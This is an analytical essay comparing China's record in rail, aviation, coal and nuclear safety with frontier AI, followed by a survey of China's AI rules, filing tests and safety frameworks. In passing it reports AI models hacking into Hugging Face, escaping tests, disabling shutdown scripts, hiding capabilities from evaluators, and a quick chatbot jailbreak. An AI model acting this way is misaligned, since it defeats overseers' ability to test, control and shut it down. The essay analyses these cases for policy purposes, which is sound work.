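Lightning had damaged the signalling equipment. Railway signals are supposed to be fail-safe, so a signal should turn red if it can no longer detect trains. After a fuse blew, this equipment kept sending the last information it had received, which was that the track was empty. Lightning had also disrupted the track circuit, so the front train's automatic protection system stopped the train. The driver needed more than seven minutes to get it moving again. By then the dispatcher had sent the second train along the same line, where the signals were green.

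The next day workers broke up the front carriage of the second train and buried it beside the viaduct. A railway ministry spokesman, Wang Yongping, said this was to give rescue machinery firm ground, and added, "Whether or not you believe it, I believe it." Few people believed him. Rescuers had just found a two-year-old girl alive in the wreckage, about 21 hours after the crash and after officials had reportedly ended the search.

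After the Wenzhou train crash, millions of angry posts appeared on Weibo, a social network then about two years old. Newspapers sent reporters, and some ignored orders to limit their coverage, but a week after the crash censors made many of them drop the story. Under this pressure, crews dug up the wreckage, the government nearly doubled the compensation for each death to 915,000 yuan, and Premier Wen Jiabao went to Wenzhou and promised an open investigation. In August the State Council also removed a vice minister of railways from the leadership of the investigation team.

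In its report, released on 28 December, 158 days after the crash, the team blamed a serious design flaw in the signalling equipment, the ministry's failure to test the equipment properly and the staff's poor response to the fault. The government punished 54 officials, including the former railway minister Liu Zhijun, who had rushed to build the network and had already lost his job over corruption.

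### Slower trains and a new regulator

Liu's successor had decided before the Wenzhou collision to cut the top speed from 350 to 300 km/h. Afterwards the State Council also lowered speeds on slower lines, temporarily stopped approving new railways and ordered safety checks. Lower speeds make crashes less severe because a train's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. The cut reduced a train's energy at top speed by about 27%. But repairing the signals was more relevant to the Wenzhou collision, which a lower top speed would not have prevented because the moving train hit the other at only about 99 km/h.

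In 2013 the government abolished the railway ministry, which had both run and regulated the trains and had its own police. A state company took over running the trains, and a separate agency took over safety regulation. Trains began running at 350 km/h again in 2017.

China's high-speed network grew to about 50,000 km by the end of 2025, several times its length at the time of the 2011 Wenzhou crash. No passenger is known to have died in a collision or derailment on it between the crash and the end of 2025. High-speed derailments on much smaller networks killed 101 people in Germany in 1998 and about 80 in Spain in 2013, though Japan has had no passenger deaths from high-speed collisions or derailments since 1964. Railway workers in China have still died in accidents, including the driver of a high-speed train that hit a landslide in Guizhou province in June 2022 and 11 track workers hit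 by a test train on an ordinary line in Kunming in November 2025.

### Why would rivals share safety technology?

The United States helped make Chinese aviation safer while competing with China in other fields, and Ding has studied why. One explanation is that a crash in one country can make passengers everywhere afraid to fly, so the strongest companies gain by helping the weakest. Nuclear companies have the same incentive, since the Fukushima accident stopped projects far from Japan.

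Ding finds that industry associations did much of this work in private. The operator of a badly run nuclear plant may hide its safety data if the public will see the plant's ranking, but share the data if only other operators will see it. Those operators can then press it to improve. Ding thinks this private shaming may work better than public shaming in some dangerous industries. The evidence is hard to check because the data is kept from researchers too. The public also has to rely on the operators and associations to be honest.

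Ding has also studied safety devices for nuclear weapons, such as electronic locks that prevent anyone from firing a weapon without a code. The United States let the Soviet Union know about these locks in the early 1960s, but refused to share the technology with China in the 1990s. Ding argues that whether countries share a safety technology depends partly on how complicated it is. A government can describe the idea of a simple lock without revealing much, but sharing a complex system requires long cooperation between engineers, which can expose secrets about the weapon itself and so needs more trust. Aircraft maintenance was an easier case because the Americans were already selling China the planes.

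### Which of the shared features mattered?

Aviation, nuclear power and high-speed rail share at least five features: few operators, central control, foreign standards, failures that are hard to hide, and the personal prestige of the country's leaders at stake. A feature that explains why an industry became safer should normally have been missing or weaker before the improvement, and it should also be missing from industries that did badly.

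| Factor | Already present when the industry was unsafe? | Present in an industry with a worse record? |
|---|---|---|
| Few operators | Yes: one ministry ran almost all trains in 2011 | Yes: Shuanghui is China's largest meat processor |
| Central control | Yes: in aviation before 2002 and in rail before 2011 | Partly: mine inspectors in Shanxi answer to Beijing |
| Foreign standards | Partly: Boeing's help began eight years before the 2002 crashes | Partly: the WHO had approved China's vaccine regulator |
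| Visible failure | Yes | Yes: explosions that kill dozens of miners |
| Leaders' prestige | Yes: high-speed rail was a national showpiece | Yes: officials kept quiet about melamine before the Olympics |

None of the five factors is enough alone. Having few operators probably makes good regulation possible, since an agency can inspect every reactor but not every farm. But the agency must also be willing to inspect them. Central control helps only when the central authorities put safety first. The railway ministry, for example, had enormous power in 2011 and used it to build quickly.

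The evidence that foreign standards improved safety is strongest in aviation, where the FAA and foreign ticket buyers could punish China for failing to meet them. But most Chinese passengers took domestic flights, which no foreign regulator could ban, and those flights became safer too. High-speed rail also became safer, and although it used imported technology, no foreign agency could stop Chinese trains from running. The threat of foreign punishment therefore cannot have been necessary for safety to improve, though it may have sped up the improvement in aviation.

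Visibility improves safety mainly after a disaster. It forced the government to act after the Wenzhou train collision, but outsiders could not see the faulty signalling design beforehand. Visibility also does not guarantee an explanation, as the China Eastern crash shows. Prestige can help or harm safety. Electricity Forum links aviation's good record to attention from top leaders, who also fly. The same concern for prestige gave railway officials a reason to open lines early and gives the government a reason to keep the China Eastern cockpit voice recording secret.

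Two changes fit the timing better. The first is that the government separated regulators from operators. The aviation administration lost ownership of the main airlines in 2002, the year Yang took over, and the railways got a separate regulator in 2013. The rail case is weaker because speeds and approvals had already changed by then. The second is that the government became willing to slow down, in aviation under Yang and in nuclear power and rail in 2011.

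Slowing down was also less disruptive in these industries than in coal. Nuclear plants supplied less than 2% of China's electricity in 2011, compared with about four fifths from coal, so a pause in nuclear approvals did not interrupt the power supply. Slower trains added less than an hour to the trip from Beijing to Shanghai. However, Yasuda's *Explaining Policy Failure in China* argues that the experimental policymaking behind China's earlier successes now works less well in aviation, as in finance and food, because the problems have become more complex and ambiguous.

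## Does this record carry over to frontier AI?

China's industrial safety record only partly carries over to frontier AI. It gives good reason to expect that companies and local officials will hide AI failures, but less reason to expect that the central government will ignore dangers it knows about. The older industries also became safer after many visible accidents, and China may not get the same chance to learn with frontier AI.

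### The case for pessimism

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the best-known pessimistic argument in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They compare China with the Soviet Union before Chernobyl and argue that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China. Drexel and Caleb Withers also wrote of the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China" in *Catalyzing Crisis* (CNAS, 2024).

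Drexel and Kelley argue from four premises: China is developing AI hastily, its safety culture is weak, its censorship prevents people from learning from accidents, and its officials mismanage crises. They support these premises mostly by citing disasters, and say little about the industries that became safer.

### Is China in too much of a hurry?

China's government wants the country to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Drexel and Kelley argue that a country trying to overtake a rival usually accepts more risk than the leader does. They also point to earlier rushes that ended in disaster, such as the Great Leap Forward, when Mao's attempt to industrialise at top speed led to a famine that killed an estimated 30 million people.

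China is in a hurry to use AI. Its "AI+" programme aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can feel the risks that worry American companies (Thorbecke 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

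Some Chinese developers may also be leaving the hardest safety work to others. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, told Thompson (*How China Thinks About AI*, 2026) that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can piggyback on American work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). This would save them effort only if American labs solve alignment and share the solution.

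In older industries, accidents often followed haste, as in aviation in the early 1990s and coal after 2021. But haste is a policy that China's leaders can change, and they chose to slow down aviation, nuclear power and high-speed rail when the country could tolerate the delay.

### How weak is the safety culture?

Drexel and Kelley cite a 2022 survey in which nearly four in five Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley added that optimism alone does not make China dangerous. Kelley sees the problem in the causes of that optimism, including a habit of putting technological promise ahead of risk.

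Public optimism is a poor guide to how engineers behave. Chinese airlines became some of the safest in the world while the country remained enthusiastic about technology. It would be more useful to know whether an engineer at an AI lab can delay a launch without damaging their career, which we can't learn from a public survey.

Safety culture has also varied greatly within China. Managers at the Liushenyu mine built false doors to hide miners from inspectors, but the coal industry's official death rate was about 99% lower in 2025 than in 2002. Drexel and Kelley go too far when they say that reforms after scandals such as melamine-tainted milk and the Wenzhou train collision "had limited impacts on public safety". High-speed rail has had a very good record since the collision, and regulators now control infant formula much more tightly, though the criticism is fairer for ordinary food.

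### Can a censored country learn from accidents?

Drexel and Kelley call it "disaster amnesia" when the state keeps accidents out of the news, so the public cannot demand changes and nothing forces the government to learn.

The industrial evidence supports only part of this. Censors cut short coverage of the Wenzhou collision, but the government still reformed the railways. China Eastern tightened its cockpit rules after the 2022 crash, although the authorities never published the findings. So officials can learn from accidents they don't let the public discuss. Publicity doesn't guarantee learning either. The whole country knew about the Tianjin explosion, and the plant at Xiangshui blew up less than four years later after some of the same failings.

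Censorship does more damage when the government is reluctant to act, because it removes the pressure to do so. This may already be happening with AI. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quietness of that debate to "control, not consent".

Secrecy also keeps lessons from spreading between companies. If one lab discovers that its model can disable a monitoring program, its competitors need to know, because their models may be able to do the same. An industry association could share such findings privately, as nuclear operators do, but only if labs are willing to report them.

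### Slow to admit, quick to act

The premise about crisis management has the most support. Drexel and Kelley describe how officials covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months, while the disease spread abroad. In the 1990s, local officials suppressed reports that contaminated blood was infecting people with HIV, and many of those officials were later promoted. In the milk scandal, Sanlu and its city government also delayed reporting the melamine.

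China often responds very quickly once the top leaders are involved. After Liushenyu, central inspectors set out within three weeks. The most likely response to a serious AI accident is therefore a delay followed by forceful intervention. This works tolerably well for a mine explosion, which is over before officials start discussing how to report it, but it would work much worse for a computer system that was still spreading.

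Even if all four premises are true, the danger may not be most severe in China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each frontier model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if a Chinese company builds it and a 1% chance if an American company does. If American companies build four times as many models at that level, they will cause twice as many disasters on average. American companies had the most capable models in late 2026, so the comparison depends heavily on how far behind China is. Drexel and Kelley acknowledged that America's lead exposed it to a high risk of damaging failures, but added that Chinese companies could copy advanced models and remove their safety features.

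*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects on political grounds that portraying a race with China serves to justify abandoning established safety standards, and it cites Drexel and Kelley among the writers who do this. But Drexel and Kelley advised American companies and the American government to strengthen their own safety work, so the objection applies to how others use their argument.

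### Does China take AI safety seriously?

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, has made the best-known case that this record carries over to frontier AI. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (August 2025), he quoted Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's remark that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control. He noted that Xi had warned the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, of "unprecedented" risks from AI, and that the national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics. He added that regulators had removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, and that China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years.

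These facts show that officials are paying attention, but they don't show that AI systems are safer. China had plenty of mine safety rules in 2026, and inspectors had penalised the Liushenyu mine at least five times before it exploded.

In late 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project used a simple, years-old trick to get DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots to explain how to make dangerous weapons and drugs. It took about five minutes, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute had needed up to seven hours to break the safeguards of some other models. The chatbots had this basic weakness even though they had gone through one of the world's strictest systems of AI regulation. Both companies have released newer models since then, and an informal test of two chatbots can't measure a whole industry.

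A better argument for optimism is that safe AI serves the Party's own interests. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Beijing is obsessed with control, so it has little reason to tolerate machines that might escape it. In coal mining, the miners bear most of the danger while owners and officials share the profits. AI is more like aviation, because a rogue system could threaten the leaders themselves, just as an unsafe plane could.

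However, it matters what the leaders most fear losing control over. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk, which according to Lee began with hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to stir up unrest. Lee also finds that Chinese developers worry more about politically sensitive content than about catastrophes. A government with these priorities may watch what a chatbot writes about the Party much more closely than whether an agent can break into a power company.

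### Boeing and Upper Big Branch

Another reply to the pessimists is that American companies also hide dangers. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal investigators found that staff had recorded hazards in an internal book but left them out of the official one that inspectors read. Staff also warned crews underground when inspectors arrived, and a superintendent admitted having a methane monitor disabled. The operators of Liushenyu hid dangers in much the same ways.

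The Boeing 737 MAX is a similar case in an industry with a far better record. Two of the planes crashed, one in Indonesia in 2018 and one in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a flight control program called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the American aviation regulator about MCAS. As a result, pilots' manuals did not mention it. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did.

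These cases show that companies in democracies also hide dangers when admitting them would hurt the company and exposure seems unlikely. But the two governments have responded differently to disasters. American investigators published long reports on both disasters, Congress questioned Boeing's chief executive, and the mine regulator published a review of its own inspectors' mistakes. China has still not released the cockpit recording from the China Eastern crash.

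The United States has had serious AI failures as well. Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models got out of control in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken out of controlled tests, according to CSET's *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (2026). Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the July break-in because more restricted American models were less useful for the work, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

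A simple count of known incidents would miss any company that kept quiet about its failures. It would make American AI look more dangerous than Chinese AI partly because OpenAI announced its failure about a week after it happened.

### AI beside six older industries

The table compares frontier AI with industries whose record is known. The entries for foreign pressure and economic priority are rough judgments.

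| Industry | Firms | Main regulator | Can inspectors measure the hazard? | Small accidents | Foreign pressure | Economic priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | About 4,500 mines in 2020 | Local governments and national inspectors | Yes, with gas sensors | Frequent | Weak | Very high |
| Chemicals | Over 5,000 producers in Jiangsu alone in 2019 | Mostly local | Partly, if firms declare what they store | Frequent | Weak | High |
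| Food | 200–300 million farmers | Mostly local | Only contaminants they test for | Frequent | Strong for exports | High |
| Drugs | Thousands | National for approvals | Yes, if trial data are honest | Frequent but hard to trace | Moderate | Moderate |
| Aviation | Dozens of airlines | National | Yes, with flight recorders | Frequent minor incidents | Strong | Moderate |
| Nuclear power | A few state groups | National | Yes, for radiation leaks | Regular minor events | Strong | Low in 2011, now higher |
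| Frontier AI | A handful of leading developers | National | Poorly | Few known | Weak to moderate | Very high |

AI most resembles China's safety successes in having few leading firms and a national regulator. The CAC could inspect every leading developer, as the nuclear regulator can inspect every reactor. Unlike the old railway ministry, the CAC does not run the companies it supervises.

That advantage shrinks once a company releases an open-weight model, because anyone can then run it and remove its safeguards. The release makes AI less like nuclear power and more like food, since thousands of strangers then have a copy. China had nearly 1,000 large language models by October 2026, according to figures cited by Thorbecke, although most were far from the frontier.

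AI most resembles the safety failures in being hard to measure. A mine has to stop work when methane passes 1%, but there is no comparable limit for a model's ability to escape control. An evaluation shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. The model may also behave better in a test than in use, much as the crew at Liushenyu shut the false door when an inspector arrived.

Foreign buyers are also less able to improve safety than they were with toys. An American importer could reject a shipment of painted toys, but people can download a Chinese open-weight model without going through an importer. Business customers who pay for a model have more influence and could demand independent tests. Even so, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the most important decisions to be made within China and the United States, not between them.

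AI's high economic priority is another bad sign, since economic priority undermined the coal crackdowns. Lee describes a divided bureaucracy in which the CAC and the security ministry mainly favour control, while the planning and industry ministries push for faster adoption. Local officials want new computing centres and impressive adoption figures, so collusion could spread to AI. Colville sees an early sign in self-driving cars. Hello, a bike-sharing company, started a self-driving business in June 2025 and planned 70,000 vehicles by 2027. Within about six months, one of its test cars had run over two pedestrians in Hunan.

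Pausing AI development would cost China's economy less than closing coal mines. In 2011, China stopped approving new nuclear reactors but kept its existing ones running. It could likewise stop companies from training more powerful models while letting everyone keep using the old ones. At first, China would lose little except ground in its race with the United States. Switching off models that businesses already depend on would be more like closing the mines in winter, and the economic cost will grow every year if China meets its AI adoption targets.

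### What if the worst accident comes first?

Every older industry became safer after visible accidents. Thousands of miners died each year before the government closed the small mines, and about a dozen airliners crashed before Yang Yuanyuan slowed the airlines' growth. In 2025 Chinese workplaces had more than 19,800 accidents, nine of which killed ten or more people. That is about 2,200 accidents for each disaster, so inspectors had many chances to learn what was going wrong.

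Frontier AI may give far fewer warnings. If warnings and disasters happen independently, with an average of ten warnings per disaster, the chance that the first disaster comes before any warning is one in 11, or 9%, and the chance that it comes before the third warning is 25%. If companies hide four out of five warnings, regulators hear of only two per disaster on average. The chance of a disaster before the first warning they hear about then rises to 33%, and before the third to 70%. Concealment can therefore leave regulators surprised by a disaster that engineers had foreseen.

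China doesn't have to wait for an accident of its own before it learns, though. The best evidence is that the government stopped approving reactors within five days of the Fukushima disaster, which harmed nobody in China and gave it less reason to act than a similar disaster at home would have.

The Hugging Face break-in was a much smaller warning, and China's response was mixed. Its regulators had included loss of control in a 2024 safety framework, and they discussed it again in a new version in September 2026. But Lee reports that the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" that same month. Nobody died in the break-in, so it doesn't show how China would respond to an AI accident as serious as Fukushima.

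### Could Beijing just pull the plug?

Some people in Beijing think the state could deal with a rogue AI system by cutting its power, shutting off the internet and arresting those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). The state has unusual power to do this. After riots in 2009, it cut off most internet access in Xinjiang, a region of more than 20 million people, for about ten months, an order that many other governments would find hard to give or enforce.

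The weak point comes before the order, when someone has to notice the problem, report it and find out where the system is running. The list at Liushenyu's entrance left out about half of the people underground. If a company had secretly given an AI agent access to outside computers, officials might have an equally incomplete list of where the agent was running.

If an AI system could copy itself quickly, a few hours of concealment could matter more than months of concealment at a mine. In the earlier chemical plant example, news of an accident could take five hours to reach the province through the official chain. If an AI system doubled its copies every hour, one copy would become 32 in that time and nearly 17 million after a day. No known AI system can spread like that, and one that did would soon run out of suitable computers.

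The threat to arrest those responsible could even lengthen the delay, because an engineer who expects to go to prison may try to fix the problem before telling anyone. A blackout in China also cannot switch off a copy of a model running in another country.

At least some Chinese regulators do not assume that shutting down an AI system would be easy. The 2024 framework warned that future AI might obtain outside resources and copy itself, according to AsiaOne. Guidelines issued in May 2026 tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour. These measures are more promising than a blackout because they could work while the system is still on the developer's computers.

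### Five forecasts

The industrial record suggests the following forecasts. The probabilities are rough judgments, and those for forecasts that begin with "if" apply only when the condition is met.

| Forecast | Basis in the record | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| If an AI accident in China kills at least ten people by the end of 2029 and becomes public, the central government will order nationwide inspections within 30 days and start to relax them within a year. | The Liushenyu campaign took 19 days to start and less than four months to ease | 75% |
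| If China makes a dangerous-capability evaluation compulsory, outside researchers will show within a year that a model which passed has a capability the test should have caught. | Melamine beat the protein test, and some copied drugs were tested against themselves | 80% |
| Of the next three cases to become public in which a Chinese frontier model enters computers it had no permission to use, outsiders will reveal at least two before the developer or the government does. | Outsiders exposed Sanlu, Jingcheng and the damaged fuel at Taishan | 70% |
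| China will not order its leading developers to stop training new models for a month or more before the end of 2028, unless an AI accident somewhere has killed people first. | Aviation, nuclear power and rail all slowed down only after disasters | 95% |
| In 2027 and 2028, the CAC's published penalties for AI services will cite content, labelling or paperwork at least ten times as often as dangerous capabilities. | Officials enforce what their superiors measure | 90% |

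The forecast about inspections differs most from what Drexel and Kelley expect, because it predicts a fast response once an accident is public. A pause before anyone had died would be the clearest sign that the industrial record is too pessimistic a guide to AI. The optimists' case would also be stronger if developers regularly announced their own models' break-ins before outsiders found them. Published safety reports are a less useful sign, because the share of releases that come with one could rise quickly without making any model safer. That share was only 3.6% of 857 model releases up to September 2026, according to an analysis that Thorbecke cites in discussing Chinese companies.

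## What do China's AI rules require, and how are they enforced?

China requires companies to test a public chatbot, submit the results to the CAC and get its approval before launch. The tests mostly concern what the chatbot writes. The binding rules do not require comparable tests of whether a model could break into a power company's computers or escape its operators' control, although voluntary guidance now describes both dangers in some detail.

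### The binding rules

The first set of rules, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose which videos an app shows. A company whose algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people must enter it in a national register within ten working days of starting the service.

The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values", prevent discrimination, use lawful training data and stop illegal output when they find it. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and an entry in the algorithm register.

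These measures regulate the service, not the model, as Hogue-Spears explains in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming*. They don't cover research or internal tools, so a company can train a model of any capability and use it in its own offices without filing anything. It is less clear how the measures apply to a company that only publishes an open-weight model for others to run.

Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 require AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry a notice that people can see or hear, plus a hidden marker in the file's data. Social media platforms must check for the marker and warn users when they find one.

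The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first national law with an article on AI safety. The article commits the state to supporting research, data and computing power and to improving risk monitoring and supervision, but it puts no specific duty on developers. The amendments also raised the law's highest fines to 10 million yuan, the same as the normal maximum for a firm responsible for an accident that kills 10 to 29 people.

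### How does a company file a chatbot?

In February 2024, TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a guide for companies that want to offer a chatbot to the public. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

The start-up begins with its training data. It samples each source before using it and drops any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It then writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and two smaller banks, one of questions the chatbot should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The 2024 document sets these pass marks:

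| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

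The company can run the tests itself or hire someone else. It sends the results, its question banks and its list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords to the CAC's provincial office, in this case the one in Zhejiang. Officials there read the documents and question the chatbot themselves. If they are satisfied, they pass the file to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision. If the CAC approves, the chatbot must display its filing number.

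If the chatbot fails, the company fixes it and tries again. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that one Hangzhou company failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked its competitors what to change, and needed months to pass. Well-prepared companies can pass much faster. Hogue-Spears notes that Baidu released Ernie Bot 16 days after the measures took effect, and that 346 services had filed by April 2025.

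An app that only connects to a chatbot somebody else has filed goes through a simpler registration with the local office.

### What do the pass marks measure?

The questions have to cover 31 risks in five groups. The first group's eight risks include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The second group covers discrimination, and the other three cover unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive fields such as medicine. The questions a chatbot should refuse come only from the first two groups.

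The 2024 document also told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for models that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test or passing score for these risks, so a company could file without measuring them.

The pass marks would also be too low for such dangers. Refusing 95% of bad requests is tolerable if the worst outcome is an offensive paragraph, but someone who wants help with a weapon can keep rewording the request. If each version has an independent 5% chance of success, 14 tries give about a 51% chance of getting an answer. In practice, a trick that works once often works repeatedly. This is consistent with how quickly Colville got dangerous instructions out of chatbots that had been through this system.

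When companies test themselves, a chatbot can also pass by luck. One that would refuse only 93% of the forbidden questions has about a 10% chance of reaching the required 95% on a random sample of 300. If the company tests it on five fresh samples, the chance of passing at least once is about 41%. Officials also ask their own questions, which makes it riskier to cheat by repeating the test until the chatbot passes, but they can ask only a limited number.

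### How the CAC enforces the rules

The most important penalty is losing access to the market. Companies that skip or fail registration risk removal from app stores, fines or suspension, according to Lawfare, which calls registration "a survival condition". The fines under the algorithm rules are small by comparison, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

Large developers also have reason to stay on good terms with regulators through informal contact, having seen how regulators treated Ant and Didi. The notes to ChinaTalk's podcast *China's Mythos Moment* describe releasing a frontier model without warning the authorities as "very bold and self-destructive behavior". Informal contact could warn the CAC early about a dangerous model. But outsiders cannot see what companies say in these conversations, and no rule requires companies to describe a model's hacking ability.

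The CAC relies on campaigns to enforce the rules on smaller companies. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase targeted unfiled services, apps that undress people in photographs, poorly managed training data and missing labels. The second targeted rumours, impersonation, pornography and harm to children. By June, regulators had acted against more than 3,500 products, the figure Tse mentions, and deleted about 960,000 pieces of content.

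This kind of campaign suits the CAC well because a missing filing number is nearly as easy to see as a closed factory. But the count of 3,500 is weak evidence about frontier AI, since most of the products were small apps and programs, and hacking or weapons capabilities were not among the campaign's main targets.

Enforcement also varies by place, because provincial offices do the first review and local offices impose many of the penalties. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing site over illegal content and suspended the writing function for 15 days. Some cities pay companies a bonus for completing a filing, so the local government gains when a local company passes. The CAC in Beijing makes the final decision on big chatbots, which limits the room for collusion. The simpler registrations have no such check, so if the problems of coal-county inspection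 appear in AI, I would expect them there first.

### Three versions of a voluntary framework

TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which goes much further than the binding rules in describing severe risks. It updates the framework every September under the CAC's guidance.

| Version | Year | What it added on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2024 | Future AI might become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control |
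| 2.0 | 2025 | AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 3.0 | 2026 | Models have resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities in tests and attacked outside systems |

The descriptions of the first two versions come from a Reuters article in The Straits Times. The Carnegie Endowment says version 2.0 focused far more on open-weight models, which Chinese developers were releasing in large numbers.

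TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as a less distant possibility. It warns that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, "even actively deceiving evaluators, hiding its true capabilities and refusing users' instructions". A box in the document cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script or deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores, behaviour that closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier. TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on the validity of safety evaluations.

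That is a serious admission for a body whose standard relies on tests. If a model can recognise a test, meeting a high pass mark may show only that it recognised the test.

The framework's priorities are less clear. Its opening principle calls "promoting the innovative development of AI the first priority", but the same sentence gives development and safety equal weight and names preventing safety risks as the starting point and the goal. Officials can therefore quote it to support either delaying a model or launching it.

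The framework is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. This is plausible because one of the CAC's own technical centres helped to write version 3.0, according to the agency's announcement.

### Agents, benchmarks and more standards

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines tell developers to get better at stopping improper behaviour, list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, according to the same Reuters article. They do not specify how good a developer's controls have to be.

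The industry ministry is developing its own AI safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that one of the ministry's research centres began recruiting companies and experts for the project in July 2026 because existing frameworks did not meet the need. The benchmark will cover six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. A model's ability to carry out a cyberattack is not one of them. The tests will include attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The benchmark lists 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as TC260's 2024 list, so the ministry may mainly be building a better test for the same hazards.

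Officials often publicize how many AI standards China has produced. The industry ministry had nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). In November the market regulator said that China had led work on 78 international AI standards, most of them for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. It also announced a guideline drafted with other countries on generative AI risks such as deepfakes and the poisoning of models with bad data (Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). A standard for a smart water meter may be useful, but it increases the total without making frontier models safer.

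More relevant standards may be coming. On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, called on countries to develop AI safety standards together, according to Sina's report on the press conference. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, says that China plans safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Standards that applied from development onward could cover models a company uses only internally, which the 2023 measures do not cover. The planned standards have no text or date so far.

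### What happened to the AI law?

The State Council listed a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. The government gave no detailed explanation. By then it was more worried about growth and catching up with the United States, and individual rules were faster to change than a comprehensive law. Legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law instead.

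The law is now back on the agenda. In July 2026 an NDRC official promised faster AI legislation to keep the technology under human control, National Business Daily reported. On 31 July the agency's spokesman said it would speed up the AI law itself, according to TMTPost's *NDRC Will Speed Up the AI Law* (2026). In August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation, which sounds like an earlier stage of work. Nobody has announced when a draft will appear or whether it will deal with dangerous capabilities.

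### How seriously should one take Xi's speech?

Xi Jinping gave his most important speech on AI so far at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He asked how humans can get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, according to Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). The first of his four proposals was openness, and the second was awareness of risk. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI "always remains under human control".

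Officials quickly adopted the wording. Framework 3.0 repeats the sentence on monitoring and human control word for word, as does a commentary published on 27 November on the website of Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal. These documents all draw on one speech, so they show that officials know the approved line, but not that each agency independently reached the same conclusion.

The Qiushi commentary calls for red lines for safety but also for "reasonable" room for industry to experiment. It suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Another Qiushi commentary, from 4 November, promotes open-source AI at length but says very little about its dangers. By contrast, Framework 3.0 acknowledges that people can remove the safeguards from an open model and that its developer cannot fix every copy.

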